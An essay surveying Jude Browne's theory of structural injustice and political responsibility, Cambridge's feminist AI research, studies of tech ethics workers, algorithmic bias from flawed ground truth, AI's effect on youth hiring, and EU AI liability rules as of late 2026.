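# Jude Browne on AI, structural injustice and political responsibility

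## Jude Browne's career and her account of structural injustice

Jude Browne is a political theorist at the University of Cambridge who writes on equality, feminist theory and the governance of technology. Her recent work concerns harms for which nobody in particular is to blame. The ordinary and mostly lawful actions of many people can combine to put a group at an unjust disadvantage, which political theorists call structural injustice. The idea is old, but the American philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) popularized the term in the 2000s, according to the survey article *Structural injustice*. Browne adopts a stricter version of Young's theory and uses it to ask who should answer for the effects of artificial intelligence and reproductive technology when no one can be found legally at fault.

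### Career

Browne's early research was on the labour market, and her book *Sex Segregation and Inequality in the Modern Labour Market* came out in 2006. In 2008 the Staples Trust, a charity, funded a director's post at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies, and Browne was the first to hold it. *University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies*, a page by SFCT, the group of family trusts that includes the Staples Trust, describes the post as the university's first permanent one of its kind. Browne has edited several collections on gender, including *Why Gender?* (2021). The Centre houses a Gender and Technology research project, and in 2023 she and three colleagues published the collection *Feminist AI*.

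In May 2024 Browne gave the Alan Turing Lecture at King's College, Cambridge, titled "AI and Political Responsibility". It drew on her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, which was published in February 2025. By the time of the lecture she was also head of Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies. Her University of Cambridge staff profile, *Professor Jude Browne*, still listed her in that post in May 2026, and as on leave from the Centre. The department's news pages had not mentioned a successor by late October. The university lists Lauren Wilcox as the Centre's director in the meantime. Browne is now writing a book with Phil Parvin called *Lay Governance*.

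### Young's theory and the case of Sandy

The fullest openly available statement of Browne's theory is her chapter "The Untraceability of Structural Injustice", in the collection *What Is Structural Injustice?*, edited by Browne and McKeown (2024). Like most work in this field, the chapter starts from an invented case in Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011.

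In Young's example, Sandy is a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall. Her landlord decides to sell the building, so she looks for a flat to rent within reach of her job and her children's school. Rents have gone up, wages have stagnated, and commuting and childcare are expensive. Property developers and other house-hunters have preferences that do not help her. Through no fault of her own, she comes to the brink of homelessness. The landlord had every right to sell, and the employers, commuters and other tenants were looking after their own affairs in the usual way. There may be some wrongdoing, such as a nasty landlord or a bad housing policy, but Young argued that such faults would not fully explain Sandy's situation.

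She still thought Sandy had suffered a wrong, though a different kind from one done by another person or by a particular government policy. By her definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while widening the opportunities of others. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in his chapter of the volume edited by Browne and McKeown, welcomes the word "threat" because a tenant who could lose her home next month is already in an unjust position, even if she keeps it.

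Courts, and most people making everyday moral judgements, use what Young called the liability model. When someone is harmed, they look for the agent who caused it, weigh the evidence, and then punish that agent or demand compensation. Young also included strict liability in this model, under which owners must pay for damage done by their property even if they neither intended it nor could have controlled it. Browne adds other tort doctrines, such as vicarious liability and the rules for several wrongdoers acting together. All of these require tracing the harm to an identifiable party, which nobody can do in Sandy's case.

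For cases like Sandy's, Young proposed the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help to sustain the background conditions shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility does not imply guilt. It concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together to monitor institutions and organise publicly to prevent suffering. Young declined to divide it into larger and smaller shares. Sandy shares it because she also rents, works and commutes.

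The distinction between guilt and political responsibility comes from Hannah Arendt, a German-American theorist who developed it while thinking about what Germans had done under Nazism. For Arendt, declaring someone guilty singles that person out for a wrongful act, whereas people hold political responsibility in common. Young kept the distinction but rejected Arendt's view that political responsibility rests on membership of a political community, which she called a mystification. She held that people become responsible through what they do or fail to do, so responsibility can cross borders, for instance from the buyer of a shirt to the factory where someone sewed it. Browne (2025) draws on this disagreement in *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, the first chapter of her book, to ask who is responsible when nobody is liable, a question she pursues through the rest of the book.

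### Untraceability as the defining feature

Young wrote repeatedly that nobody can trace a particular person's disadvantage directly to particular acts. Browne thinks readers have overlooked the importance of this point, and she treats untraceability as the defining feature of structural injustice. In her account, an injustice that can be traced to an agent at fault is a fault-based injustice, even if it is widespread and closely tied to poverty or prejudice. She acknowledges that her version is stricter than anything in Young's unfinished work.

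Browne begins with "structural actions", her name for the habits, expressed beliefs and everyday choices that contribute to an injustice in ways too complex to trace, such as living in a particular place or commuting to work. Law and prevailing morality both permit these actions, so what counts as one depends on the time and place, as she concedes in a note. She also concedes that nobody ever proves causation perfectly. Courts accept consistent correlations as good enough, and tort law works on that basis. But she claims that some connections are too convoluted to meet even that standard.

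In practice, the two kinds of injustice occur together. Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, who published a book on structural injustice in 2019, count human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as familiar examples of it, and they doubt that anyone can sort real cases into neat categories. Browne agrees that economic precarity drives people into the hands of traffickers and that the two kinds of injustice may be very hard to separate. The trafficker still commits a traceable wrong, and the liability model is the right tool for addressing it. The poverty that made the victim easy to recruit is a separate problem, which a conviction does not change.

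Most writers conclude from such cases that Young drew her line too starkly. Wolff reports this as the view of several critics and says it is surely correct, at least where powerful people build oppressive structures on purpose. Browne concludes that the line should be sharper. In the 2025 chapter she says this "goes against the grain of current thinking". The collection's introduction supports that description, naming McKeown, Virginia Mantouvalou, and Alison Jaggar with Theresa Tobin among contributors who call readily traceable injustices structural. Her reason is political. As long as people recognise an injustice only when they can blame somebody for it, they will see Sandy's trouble as bad luck and politicians can ignore it. With a sharp line, people can ask how much of any harm would remain after the courts had dealt with every culprit.

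Untraceability is not enough to define structural injustice, though, since nobody can say whose car caused a traffic jam either. Wolff gives the example of millions of shoppers who move online and so ruin hundreds of shops. This does real harm, but whether it is unjust is open to dispute. He separates the existence of a social structure, the harm it does to a group, and the judgement that this harm is unjust, and he finds that judgement easiest to make where the group was already badly off. David Estlund raises a stronger doubt. According to Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, Estlund compares structural harms to natural disasters and asks whether anyone has a grievance where no one has done wrong. Browne answers a similar complaint by the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who suggested that Sandy might be a victim of mere misfortune. She replies that human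 action produces Sandy's situation, often quite predictably, whereas it does not produce an earthquake. This explains why the people who contribute have some responsibility, but not which outcomes are unjust. For that, one has to go back to what Young says about domination and deprivation.

### How an injustice can change category

Browne differs from Young on the role of political responsibility. Young matched political responsibility to structural injustice, and legal and moral responsibility to fault-based injustice. Browne regards political responsibility as a stage that comes before action on either kind of injustice. Her example is the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg's speech at a United Nations climate conference in 2018. Thunberg asked people to change a way of life for which no one in particular is at fault. She also asked companies and states to stop doing things already recognisable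 as wrong, and to make new rules where none existed. Political action of this sort can aim to establish liability.

An injustice can therefore move from one category to the other. The broadcaster David Attenborough told the British Parliament in 2019 that fifty years earlier "we didn't know that we were changing the climate". Browne argues that people could not have known, because their actions were untraceable. Scientists then developed better methods, recycling plastic became a moral expectation, and campaigners can build on this to press for a legal ban on some uses of plastic. She thinks machine learning may expose further connections, since it can find patterns in the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people at once. Traceable injustices can also become untraceable, for example when people hand tasks to deep neural networks whose decisions no one can follow. For injustices that may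 never become traceable, she wants large-scale remedies, which can include legal duties that bind people without proof that they were at fault.

In the climate example, scientists have traced global warming to combined emissions, but nobody can trace one commuter's exhaust to one flooded house. People learned how emissions cause warming, and new norms and laws then made certain acts wrongful without any finer tracing. "Traceable" in Browne's chapter therefore seems to cover both knowing that a kind of act contributes to a kind of harm and knowing whose act harmed whom. In Sandy's case the second kind of knowledge is missing, but the first is at least partly available, since anyone who studies housing can explain a good deal about why rents rise. Several of Browne's disputes with her critics depend on which of the two she means.

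### Imperfect responsibility

Young was inconsistent about what people owe when they contribute to an injustice without being at fault. Browne points out that Young calls political responsibility a duty on one page of her book and denies that it is a duty on another. Browne prefers the later passage, where Young says that people must carry out their responsibilities but have considerable discretion over how.

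Browne develops this with an idea from Reiman, whom she otherwise thinks mistaken. He mentions in passing that help for someone like Sandy could be an "imperfect duty", the term moral philosophers use for a duty, such as charity, that leaves people latitude over when and how to act and how much to do. Browne keeps this latitude, but she bases people's imperfect political responsibility on their part in the processes behind the injustice rather than on charity or pity. How much they should do depends on their position and resources. A person may have to do little or nothing about one injustice, but take concerted action with others on another.

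She draws support from Amartya Sen's 2004 argument that, since no individual can do everything needed to secure everyone's human rights, each person should give the matter reasonable consideration and judge where he or she can make a difference. On this view, we can still owe something to people we have not harmed. Browne also cites Tamara Jugov and Lea Ypi's worry that victims are among the people who sustain an unjust structure, and that a strict duty to resist it would burden them most. If the responsibility is discretionary, Sandy does not have to organise a tenants' campaign while she looks for somewhere to sleep.

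### Sangiovanni and the fifty million switches

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks the liability model can deal with structural injustice. He argues that if people keep up habits that push a social group into an inferior position, even though they have reasonable alternatives, their indifference is itself objectionable. He would class structural injustice as indirect discrimination, the legal term for conduct that looks neutral but disadvantages a particular group.

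In a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit, a man is wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each in a different household. Everyone knows that no single switch makes a difference he can feel, but that together they cause him severe pain. The same switches control the house lights, so nobody can light a room without adding to the current unless the households organise to rewire the network.

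Browne calls Sangiovanni's challenge to Young's argument the most difficult one and makes two replies. First, torture is nothing like the accepted background of ordinary life that Young wanted to question. Second, the connection between people's actions and the harm is too direct. We know exactly who is hurting the man, someone is plainly liable for wiring him up, and some common-sense changes to the lighting would end it. In real structural injustice, a person has no such reasonable alternative, because individuals cannot by themselves create alternatives to the ordinary practices of everyday life.

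Browne's second reply is slightly too strong. Sangiovanni's householders also need to act collectively to solve their problem, so they resemble Sandy's neighbours more than Browne allows. The cases still differ in what people know. In *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the collection, Jugov (2025) bases Browne's reply on this difference: the people at the switches know how to stop taking part, but it is much less clear how anyone could stop taking part in racism or global capitalism. Jugov calls the chapter excellent and reads it as a defence of the view that structural injustice has a dimension that cannot be reduced to a sum of individual wrongs. This version of the argument is stronger, though it depends at least as much on people's uncertainty about the remedy as on untraceability.

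### Nussbaum and the problem of scale

Martha Nussbaum raised her objection in the foreword to Young's book. Nussbaum argues that if a person has a forward-looking responsibility for some injustice and does not take it up before the time for acting has passed, she has failed to do what she ought to have done. Nussbaum sees no reason not to call her guilty.

Browne answers with her own example, Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs with her partner and children because she has to reach a job in the centre. Rosa adds very slightly to the demand that prices poorer people out. Browne thinks it would be well worth Rosa's while to campaign for affordable housing, but concludes that if she only votes for councillors who promise to deal with homelessness, she is responsible but not at fault. Nobody could trace a particular person's homelessness to her tenancy. Rosa is also remotely connected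 to many other injustices, and Browne asks whether she must actively take up two thousand of them, or perhaps twenty thousand. By Nussbaum's logic she would have to take up all of them, which would make politics impossible. Browne calls this the liability scale problem.

This refutes the idea that Rosa is guilty over every injustice she does not fight, but it is less effective against a more modest form of Nussbaum's point. Suppose someone with time and money never acts against any of the twenty thousand. An imperfect duty lets people choose when to act, but on the usual understanding this person has broken it by never acting. Young herself said that people can and should be criticized for failing to act, as Catherine Lu stresses in her chapter of the collection. If Browne agrees, she differs little from Nussbaum, but if she does not, it is hard to see what makes the responsibility binding.

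Goodin and Barry question the same point in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*. In Gentile's account, they ask why people should feel compelled to act for the future when they know nobody will blame them later if they fail. They add that Young's reasons for not assigning responsibility for the past would count equally against assigning it for the future. Browne has an answer to the second objection. Assigning responsibility for the past requires finding out who did what to whom, while planning reform requires only a rough idea of who is in a position to help. Her chapter offers no evidence on the first objection, which is about motives.

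Jugov worries more about governments than about people like Rosa. If states and political elites get what she calls a "free pass" for responsibilities they neglected in the past, they may have less incentive to take them up in future.

### McKeown and the powerful

Maeve McKeown, Browne's co-editor, centres her own theory on power. She criticises Young for mixing two incompatible accounts of social structures and, more importantly, for saying too little about people who could change them. She distinguishes three types of structural injustice. Pure injustice is neither intended nor foreseeable, and no one has the capacity to put it right. Avoidable injustice is foreseeable, but agents who could remedy it fail to. Deliberate injustice continues because powerful agents perpetuate it for profit, as when a multinational clothing company lobbies and sets lax standards to keep sweatshop labour cheap.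 McKeown holds the powerful morally responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustice. She doubts that there are any pure cases, but considers climate change the best candidate.

McKeown classes Sandy's predicament as avoidable. Drawing on Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee, she notes that 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, while 90 per cent of tenants do not. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Landlords could also charge less rent, and governments could pay for housing vouchers, but McKeown says the political will is missing.

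Browne notes in her chapter that her view is in tension with McKeown's, but she doesn't argue the point. The introduction to the collection says only that she prefers to think about how injustices shift between being structural and being fault-based, rather than divide structural injustice into types. Her answer to Powers and Faden suggests she would say that the clothing company commits a traceable wrong, so the liability model applies. In this case, then, the two editors disagree mainly about the label, since both would hold the company to account.

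They differ more deeply over the avoidable cases. A government that could fund legal aid and does not is easy to identify, and it can foresee the evictions. If not funding legal aid is a fault, a large part of Young's central example falls under the liability model, and Browne's category shrinks to whatever no government could have prevented. If it is not a fault, the government is no more to blame than Rosa. Browne lists inadequate government policy among the possible wrongs in Sandy's story, which suggests that she would call it a fault. Following Young, she adds that such wrongs do not account for everything that happened to Sandy, but she does not say how much they leave unexplained.

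## Feminist research on how AI companies work

People who build AI systems can contribute to unjust outcomes through their ordinary work, without anyone being at fault. One response is to try to change how they think and work. Browne led a Cambridge project that did this between 2020 and 2022. Its researchers used feminist theory to study the AI industry and offered the industry their results.

### The Gender and Technology project

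The Centre for Gender Studies ran the project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute for research on AI and society. Browne led the project with Stephen Cave, who directs the institute. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, who then published as Kerry Mackereth, were the postdoctoral researchers, and Christina Gaw funded the work.

On its page *Gender & Technology Research Project*, the Centre for Gender Studies describes a gap between academic research on AI's gendered effects and the development of products, which the project was meant to close. The project promised companies practical tools for making AI more equitable, drawing on intersectional feminism, which studies how gender combines with race, class, age and disability. It also hoped to help its industry partners benefit from AI's "immense potential" while limiting the harm. Industry's methods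 were meant to inform gender studies in turn.

Part of the reasoning was that AI is less neutral than people suppose. A system can reproduce the inequalities of the society that built it, so an attempt to reduce inequality with AI may increase it. For example, some firms sell hiring software as a cure for human prejudice, a claim Drage and McInerney questioned in a paper. Drage also worked with computer science students on an interactive tool that demonstrates the faulty logic of video-interview software, which supposedly deduces a candidate's personality from their face. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the tool in *AI and Gender*.

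The project also considered whether the make-up of the AI workforce affects the products it makes. If it does, companies could make fairer products by changing whom they hire and what their staff know. In its offer to industry, the project assumed that companies would want to do this, or at least that fairness and commercial success would not conflict too often.

### Workers at one AI company

The project's researchers collected data from tech workers at a major AI company in 2020 and 2021 to learn which ethical issues the workers found most pressing. They published the results in 2024 as *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*. Other researchers had begun to examine how companies apply published ethics principles, but this team put the workers' own accounts first and used feminist ideas to interpret them.

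Their first finding was that the word "bias" caused so much confusion that they thought it could not serve the ethical purpose people expect it to. This is plausible because the word has several technical meanings. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average. In a neural network, a bias is a number added to a unit's input. Most other people mean prejudice. Suppose a model learns to predict a firm's hiring decisions from records in which managers passed over qualified women. An engineer could call the model unbiased because it may predict those decisions very accurately, while the women it rejects would call it biased. If a company tells its staff to remove bias, two teams can both comply in good faith and do quite different things.

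The workers also did not necessarily connect the company's diversity, equality and inclusion policies with the development of AI. The researchers think this undermines ethics initiatives. A team that sees diversity as a matter for the personnel department has little reason to ask who tested its product or who it works badly for. But the workers may have been partly right, because hiring a more varied team does not by itself change the training data, the deadline or what the customer wants.

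The third finding concerned "legacy systems", meaning old software that a company still depends on. Workers were particularly worried about monitoring and maintaining these unwieldy systems, which made it hard to create and deploy new and more ethical products. Better concepts would not help much here, because an engineer may know exactly what is wrong with an old system but have no time or budget to replace it. Such systems resemble the structures in Browne's theory, since many people add to them over the years, each for a sensible reason, and some have since left. But unlike a housing market, which no one person can rebuild, an old system can be replaced if the company's managers decide to pay for it.

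A study of one company can show that these problems can exist at a major developer, but not how common they are. Firms differ in their jargon, training and the age of their software. The data also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which brought AI and arguments about its ethics to a much larger public. Research at other firms helps show which findings are likely to hold more widely.

### Do workers lack understanding or power?

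The findings on bias and diversity suggest that workers need better ideas, which feminist scholars could provide. Other researchers have focused more on workers' lack of power.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They approached more than 150, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The ethics workers generally found their colleagues agreeable, but this goodwill achieved little. Product teams were under pressure to launch on time and often consulted ethics workers only after training a model. Companies rewarded staff for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. People who spoke up risked their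 careers, and interviewees thought the risk was greater for those from marginalised groups.

One interviewee, given the name Kate by the researchers, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she found the words too loaded. She told them she was there to help them make a better product. The Cambridge researchers worried that an ethical term wasn't having its intended effect, but Kate made more progress by avoiding such terms. Her method works when the fairer product is also the one the company wants to sell. The intern with three bosses had a harder task because his company made its money from users' engagement. He had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restraining it, and he never saw strong enough evidence.

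A case in Widder, Zhen and colleagues' *It's about power* (2023) shows more clearly that understanding a problem is different from having the power to fix it. They surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer noticed a problem in a crane safety simulation. His employer took him seriously because there had been several well-publicised crane accidents, investigated, and found a data entry error. On another project, a client wanted software that would round off the coordinates of houses, which would have denied some people insurance. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for houses near the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He understood both problems and had a reasonable fix for the second, so his understanding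 cannot explain why only the first was solved.

Widder and colleagues found that money and immigration status limited what people felt able to do about their concerns. An engineer who loses a job that their visa depends on may have very little time to find another. The size of the concern mattered too. Managers would sometimes fix a bug, but an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to payday lending. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training should help engineers spot problems and also gain the power to solve them, preferably by acting together.

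These results depend partly on whom the researchers asked. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so they were unlikely to meet engineers who had failed to notice a problem. Ali and colleagues spoke mainly to ethics specialists, who are unlikely to be confused about "bias". They still found a good deal of ignorance among other staff. A director at a company that academics had criticised for racially biased algorithms said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that the people who lack understanding may include those with the power to act.

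A larger survey suggests that this lack of power is less widespread. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, of whom 123 said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. About a quarter of these 123 could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem, but most could at least some of the time. Commercial priorities also interfered with ethical considerations, according to 14 of the 22 respondents who said their employer put market deadlines first and 14 of the 25 whose employers put investors first.

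Olson and colleagues also found some support for the Cambridge finding on diversity. About two-thirds of their respondents did not believe that employees' identities affect which ethical issues they prioritise. Yet women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to say that their employers valued their opinions on ethics, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues' interviews would suggest. Much of this is probably because the sample consisted largely of white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, and 72 participants were South African. The researchers suggest that South African companies are managed more inclusively, influenced by the communal philosophy of Ubuntu, but the survey cannot separate the effect of gender or race from that of country.

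On balance, the evidence suggests that once someone has noticed a problem, a lack of power is a bigger obstacle than confusion, at least when the solution costs money, though confusion makes the lack of power worse. A social scientist told Ali and colleagues that it was hard to win executives' support when neither the law nor the research was clear about what fairness required. When a colleague urged engineers to test their models for fairness, they asked whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no answer. Better training could therefore strengthen a worker's case, but someone more senior still has to accept it. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, after which a sensitive product could need a committee's approval, and they mostly liked the system. Interviewees also agreed that regulation would make executives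 take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. Some feared that uniform rules could backfire, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic data.

It matters for Browne's theory that identifiable people create many of these obstacles, for example by setting the launch date or refusing the budget. When executives can foresee the harm and afford to prevent it, the case looks more like McKeown's avoidable injustice than like Sandy's predicament as Browne understands it.

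### The collection *Feminist AI*

The project also produced a book, *Feminist AI* (2023), edited by Browne, Cave and colleagues. Its publisher presents it as the first volume to bring together leading feminist thinkers from across disciplines on the social impact of AI. It covers much more than companies. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, its 21 chapters range from the history of the programming language Logo to a critique of predictive policing. Other contributors write about sex robots, autonomous weapons and African women's control over their data. Browne has a chapter on structural injustice.

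Chapter 5 deals with who becomes an AI engineer. Cave, Kanta Dihal, Drage and McInerney studied popular and influential films from 1920 to 2020, and *Who Makes AI?* summarises the results. They began with 1,413 films and found 142 that featured AI, of which 86 showed or mentioned its makers. Of the 116 makers, nine were female, including an alien and an emoji. The earliest of the nine was Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997). The films presented 38 makers as geniuses, 37 of them male. In *Transcendence* (2014), Evelyn Caster has a doctorate and can take apart and rebuild her husband's AI system, but at a public lecture her job is to introduce him.

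The researchers argue that such films discourage women from entering the field, which may lead to products that work badly for women. Their count shows that the films underrepresent women even compared with the real workforce, which is 22 per cent female by the figure they cite. The count does not measure how films affect careers, and for that they rely on other research, including experiments on how an emphasis on brilliance lowers women's interest in a field. They also cite a survey in which 63 per cent of women in science and technology called Dana Scully of *The X-Files* a role model. That figure deserves some caution because 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series, was one of the survey's publishers. Having more women in the industry would not necessarily give women more influence over products, since the researchers note that women in AI often have lower-status jobs such as software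 testing.

Discussions of AI pay less attention to age than to gender or race. Nyrup, Chu and Falco try to correct this in chapter 18, *Digital Ageism, Algorithmic Bias and Feminist Critical Theory*. They coin the term "digital ageism" for the way technological development and inequality between age groups affect each other. One of their examples is medical technology that diagnoses older patients less accurately. They also discuss the belief that younger people are inevitably better with new devices. They use the work of Young and the philosopher Sally Haslanger to argue that technical limitations and the shortage of older people in design teams are both part of a structural inequality that reinforces itself.

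*Digital Ageism*, a 2022 article by Chu, Nyrup and colleagues, had already described the cycle. Designers, who are mostly younger, overlook what older people need, and their products don't allow for normal changes in perception, thinking and movement. Older people then find the products harder to use and adopt fewer of them. This can leave developers with less data on older users and less reason to design for them next time. Researchers have sometimes added to the problem by excluding people over an arbitrary age, such as 50 or 60. Of the chapters on particular groups, this one comes closest to Young's theory, because the cycle can continue without any designer disliking old people. A designer who understands the cycle can recruit older testers but cannot supply the missing medical data alone.

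In the fourth chapter, *Feminism confronts AI*, Wajcman and Young (2023) examine why women remain under-represented in the AI workforce. They also criticise computer scientists' attempts to reduce bias, because they doubt there can be an objective measure of fairness. If they are right, then even if every engineer properly understood the word "bias", someone would still have to choose what counts as fair, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else.

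Reviewers liked *Feminist AI*. Ericka Johnson (2025) calls it "a true tour de force" and thinks its attention to power gives its varied chapters a sense of cohesion. Johnson's main complaint was that only chapters 5, 12 and 18 were free to read at first, although the rest later appeared to be available too. Kimberlyn Harrison sorts the chapters into histories, critiques and attempts to imagine alternatives, and compares the book's potential reach with that of Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. Harrison recommends the collection to technology practitioners as well as academics. Neither reviewer considers how a product team would use it, which is a harder test for a project that had promised industry practical tools.

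## Her case against relying on liability and voluntary codes

The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed thought fines would make executives take ethics seriously. Liability works on the same principle, since a firm that has to pay for the harm its product does has a reason to test the product first. Liability also compensates victims and gives courts a question they can settle on evidence. One injured person with a lawyer can start a case, whereas Sandy, the tenant in Young's example, has to wait for a political majority to take an interest in rents.

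Browne accepts most of this. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she calls it "vitally important" to identify who is to blame for wrongdoing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, the second chapter of her book, Browne (2025) describes most thinking about AI's dangers as fault-based and calls such approaches vital. She considers the European Union's AI Act "by far the most comprehensive" effort to identify the people at fault for harm, or to discourage them in advance. But she argues that too little thought goes into how AI changes the structure of society. She had published some of these ideas in 2023, in her chapter of *Feminist AI*.

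### Ground truth and opaque models

A machine-learning system usually needs examples of right answers. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, describe how developers build a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Eye doctors score photographs of the retina for severity, and engineers train the system on one set of scored photographs and test it on another. The engineers treat the doctors' scores in the test set, called the ground truth, as correct. If the system's score differs from the doctors' score, it counts as an error, even if the doctors were mistaken.

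Some ground truths are much less reliable than an eye doctor's opinion. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but they trained it to predict medical spending. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs and selected too few of them. Its predictions of spending showed no significant racial difference, so an engineer who checked it only against its ground truth would have found nothing wrong.

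An AI system can turn past decisions into a standard for future ones. Browne's chapter, which she names after ground truth, covers how human bias becomes consolidated in AI. Kasirzadeh writes in *Algorithmic fairness and structural injustice* that algorithmic fairness researchers mostly propose mathematical metrics. These can be useful, but a metric that compares predictions with the ground truth cannot reveal a fault in the ground truth.

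Browne also mentions that opaque models can make traceable harms untraceable, because developers often cannot explain why a large neural network gave one answer rather than another. If a bank had a written policy of refusing loans in certain postcodes, a lawyer could cite it in court. A network might refuse the same people because of some combination of hundreds of details, and the bank might not know which.

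Still, a claimant can often show that a system treats people unfairly without knowing how it works inside. Researchers discovered the problem with the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' actual health. Legislators can also make proof easier. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it would not help someone whom an algorithm had discriminated against, but lawmakers could extend the presumption to discrimination cases.

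Opacity is therefore a weaker reason to look beyond liability than the harms that would remain if every model were transparent. The hospital algorithm's developers could train it on a better measure of illness, but that would not change doctors' assumptions about Black patients, the distance to the nearest hospital or patients' distrust of medicine. Himmelreich and Lim give all three as possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients.

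Other harms arise before anyone has built a model. Lin and Chen note that cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much American research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers also need many digital records, which hospitals in rich countries are more likely to have. A model for cystic fibrosis could be accurate and perfectly transparent while people with sickle cell anaemia still had no model for their disease.

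### A rejected applicant and a missing job

Lin and Chen also mention Amazon's recruiting tool, covered in Browne's chapter too, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Suppose an employer used a similar tool to reject a programmer. Her lawyer could submit two CVs that differed only in that word and compare the scores. She could also ask how many women the tool had turned down, and whose hiring decisions its maker had used as ground truth. The court might have to divide the blame between the maker and the employer, but it could identify both. If the programmer won, she would get compensation, and the maker would have a good reason to fix the tool.

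Now suppose that the programmer is 22 and the job does not exist. A manager has found that two senior programmers with an AI agent can do the whole team's work, so has not replaced a junior who left. Thousands of managers have done the same. None of them has dismissed her, turned her down or broken a law. An economist might estimate how many junior posts have gone, but could not identify the firm that would have hired her. This case closely fits Browne's account of untraceable harm, and her chapter's section on human labour takes up John Maynard Keynes's idea of "technological unemployment".

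It is not yet clear how often this happens. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. That looks like the programmer's situation, since firms can cut hiring without making anyone redundant. But Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell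 in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers do not currently agree on how much AI contributes to the shortage of first jobs, let alone on which firm's decision harmed which graduate. Housing researchers can say more about the causes of Sandy's rent. The shortage could still count as unjust under Young's definition, which includes losing the means to develop one's capacities, because many people learn their trade in a junior post. The argument is strongest for graduates whose parents cannot support them while they look for work.

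### Other structural accounts of AI

Lin and Chen would also see the rejected applicant's case as structural. They treat AI bias as a form of structural injustice that exists whenever AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. Following Young's social connection model, they recommend actions for people in many positions besides software engineers. Their approach does not require separating traceable harms from untraceable ones, which is useful because the two often occur together. But Browne's stricter definition has the advantage of making it harder for the maker of a defective tool to present itself as one participant among many.

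Himmelreich and Lim pay more attention to what makes an outcome unjust. They divide structural injustice into a structural explanation, of the kind social scientists already use, and a theory of justice for evaluating the result. Untraceability alone gives no basis for that evaluation. They also present equity in AI as a demand of justice rather than a matter of complying with the ethical codes that technology companies often write for themselves. Their view of responsibility is close to Young's.

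Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, are more willing to criticise particular decisions. They argue that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust when there is background structural injustice. A court or bank that relies on such a system is easy to identify, so on this view a wrong can be traced to it even if the background injustice can't be traced to anyone. Browne's theory can accommodate this, provided law or prevailing morality comes to treat such reliance as wrongful.

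### Liability law in late 2026

The AI Act helps victims identify who is at fault, but it also requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including recruitment software, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight before anything goes wrong. It is still fault-based in Browne's broad sense, because a regulator can fine a company only for breaking a rule.

Companies do not have to meet most of these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The law that Browne calls the most comprehensive attempt of its kind will therefore do little about biased recruitment tools until December 2027, although the rejected programmer could still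 sue under ordinary discrimination law.

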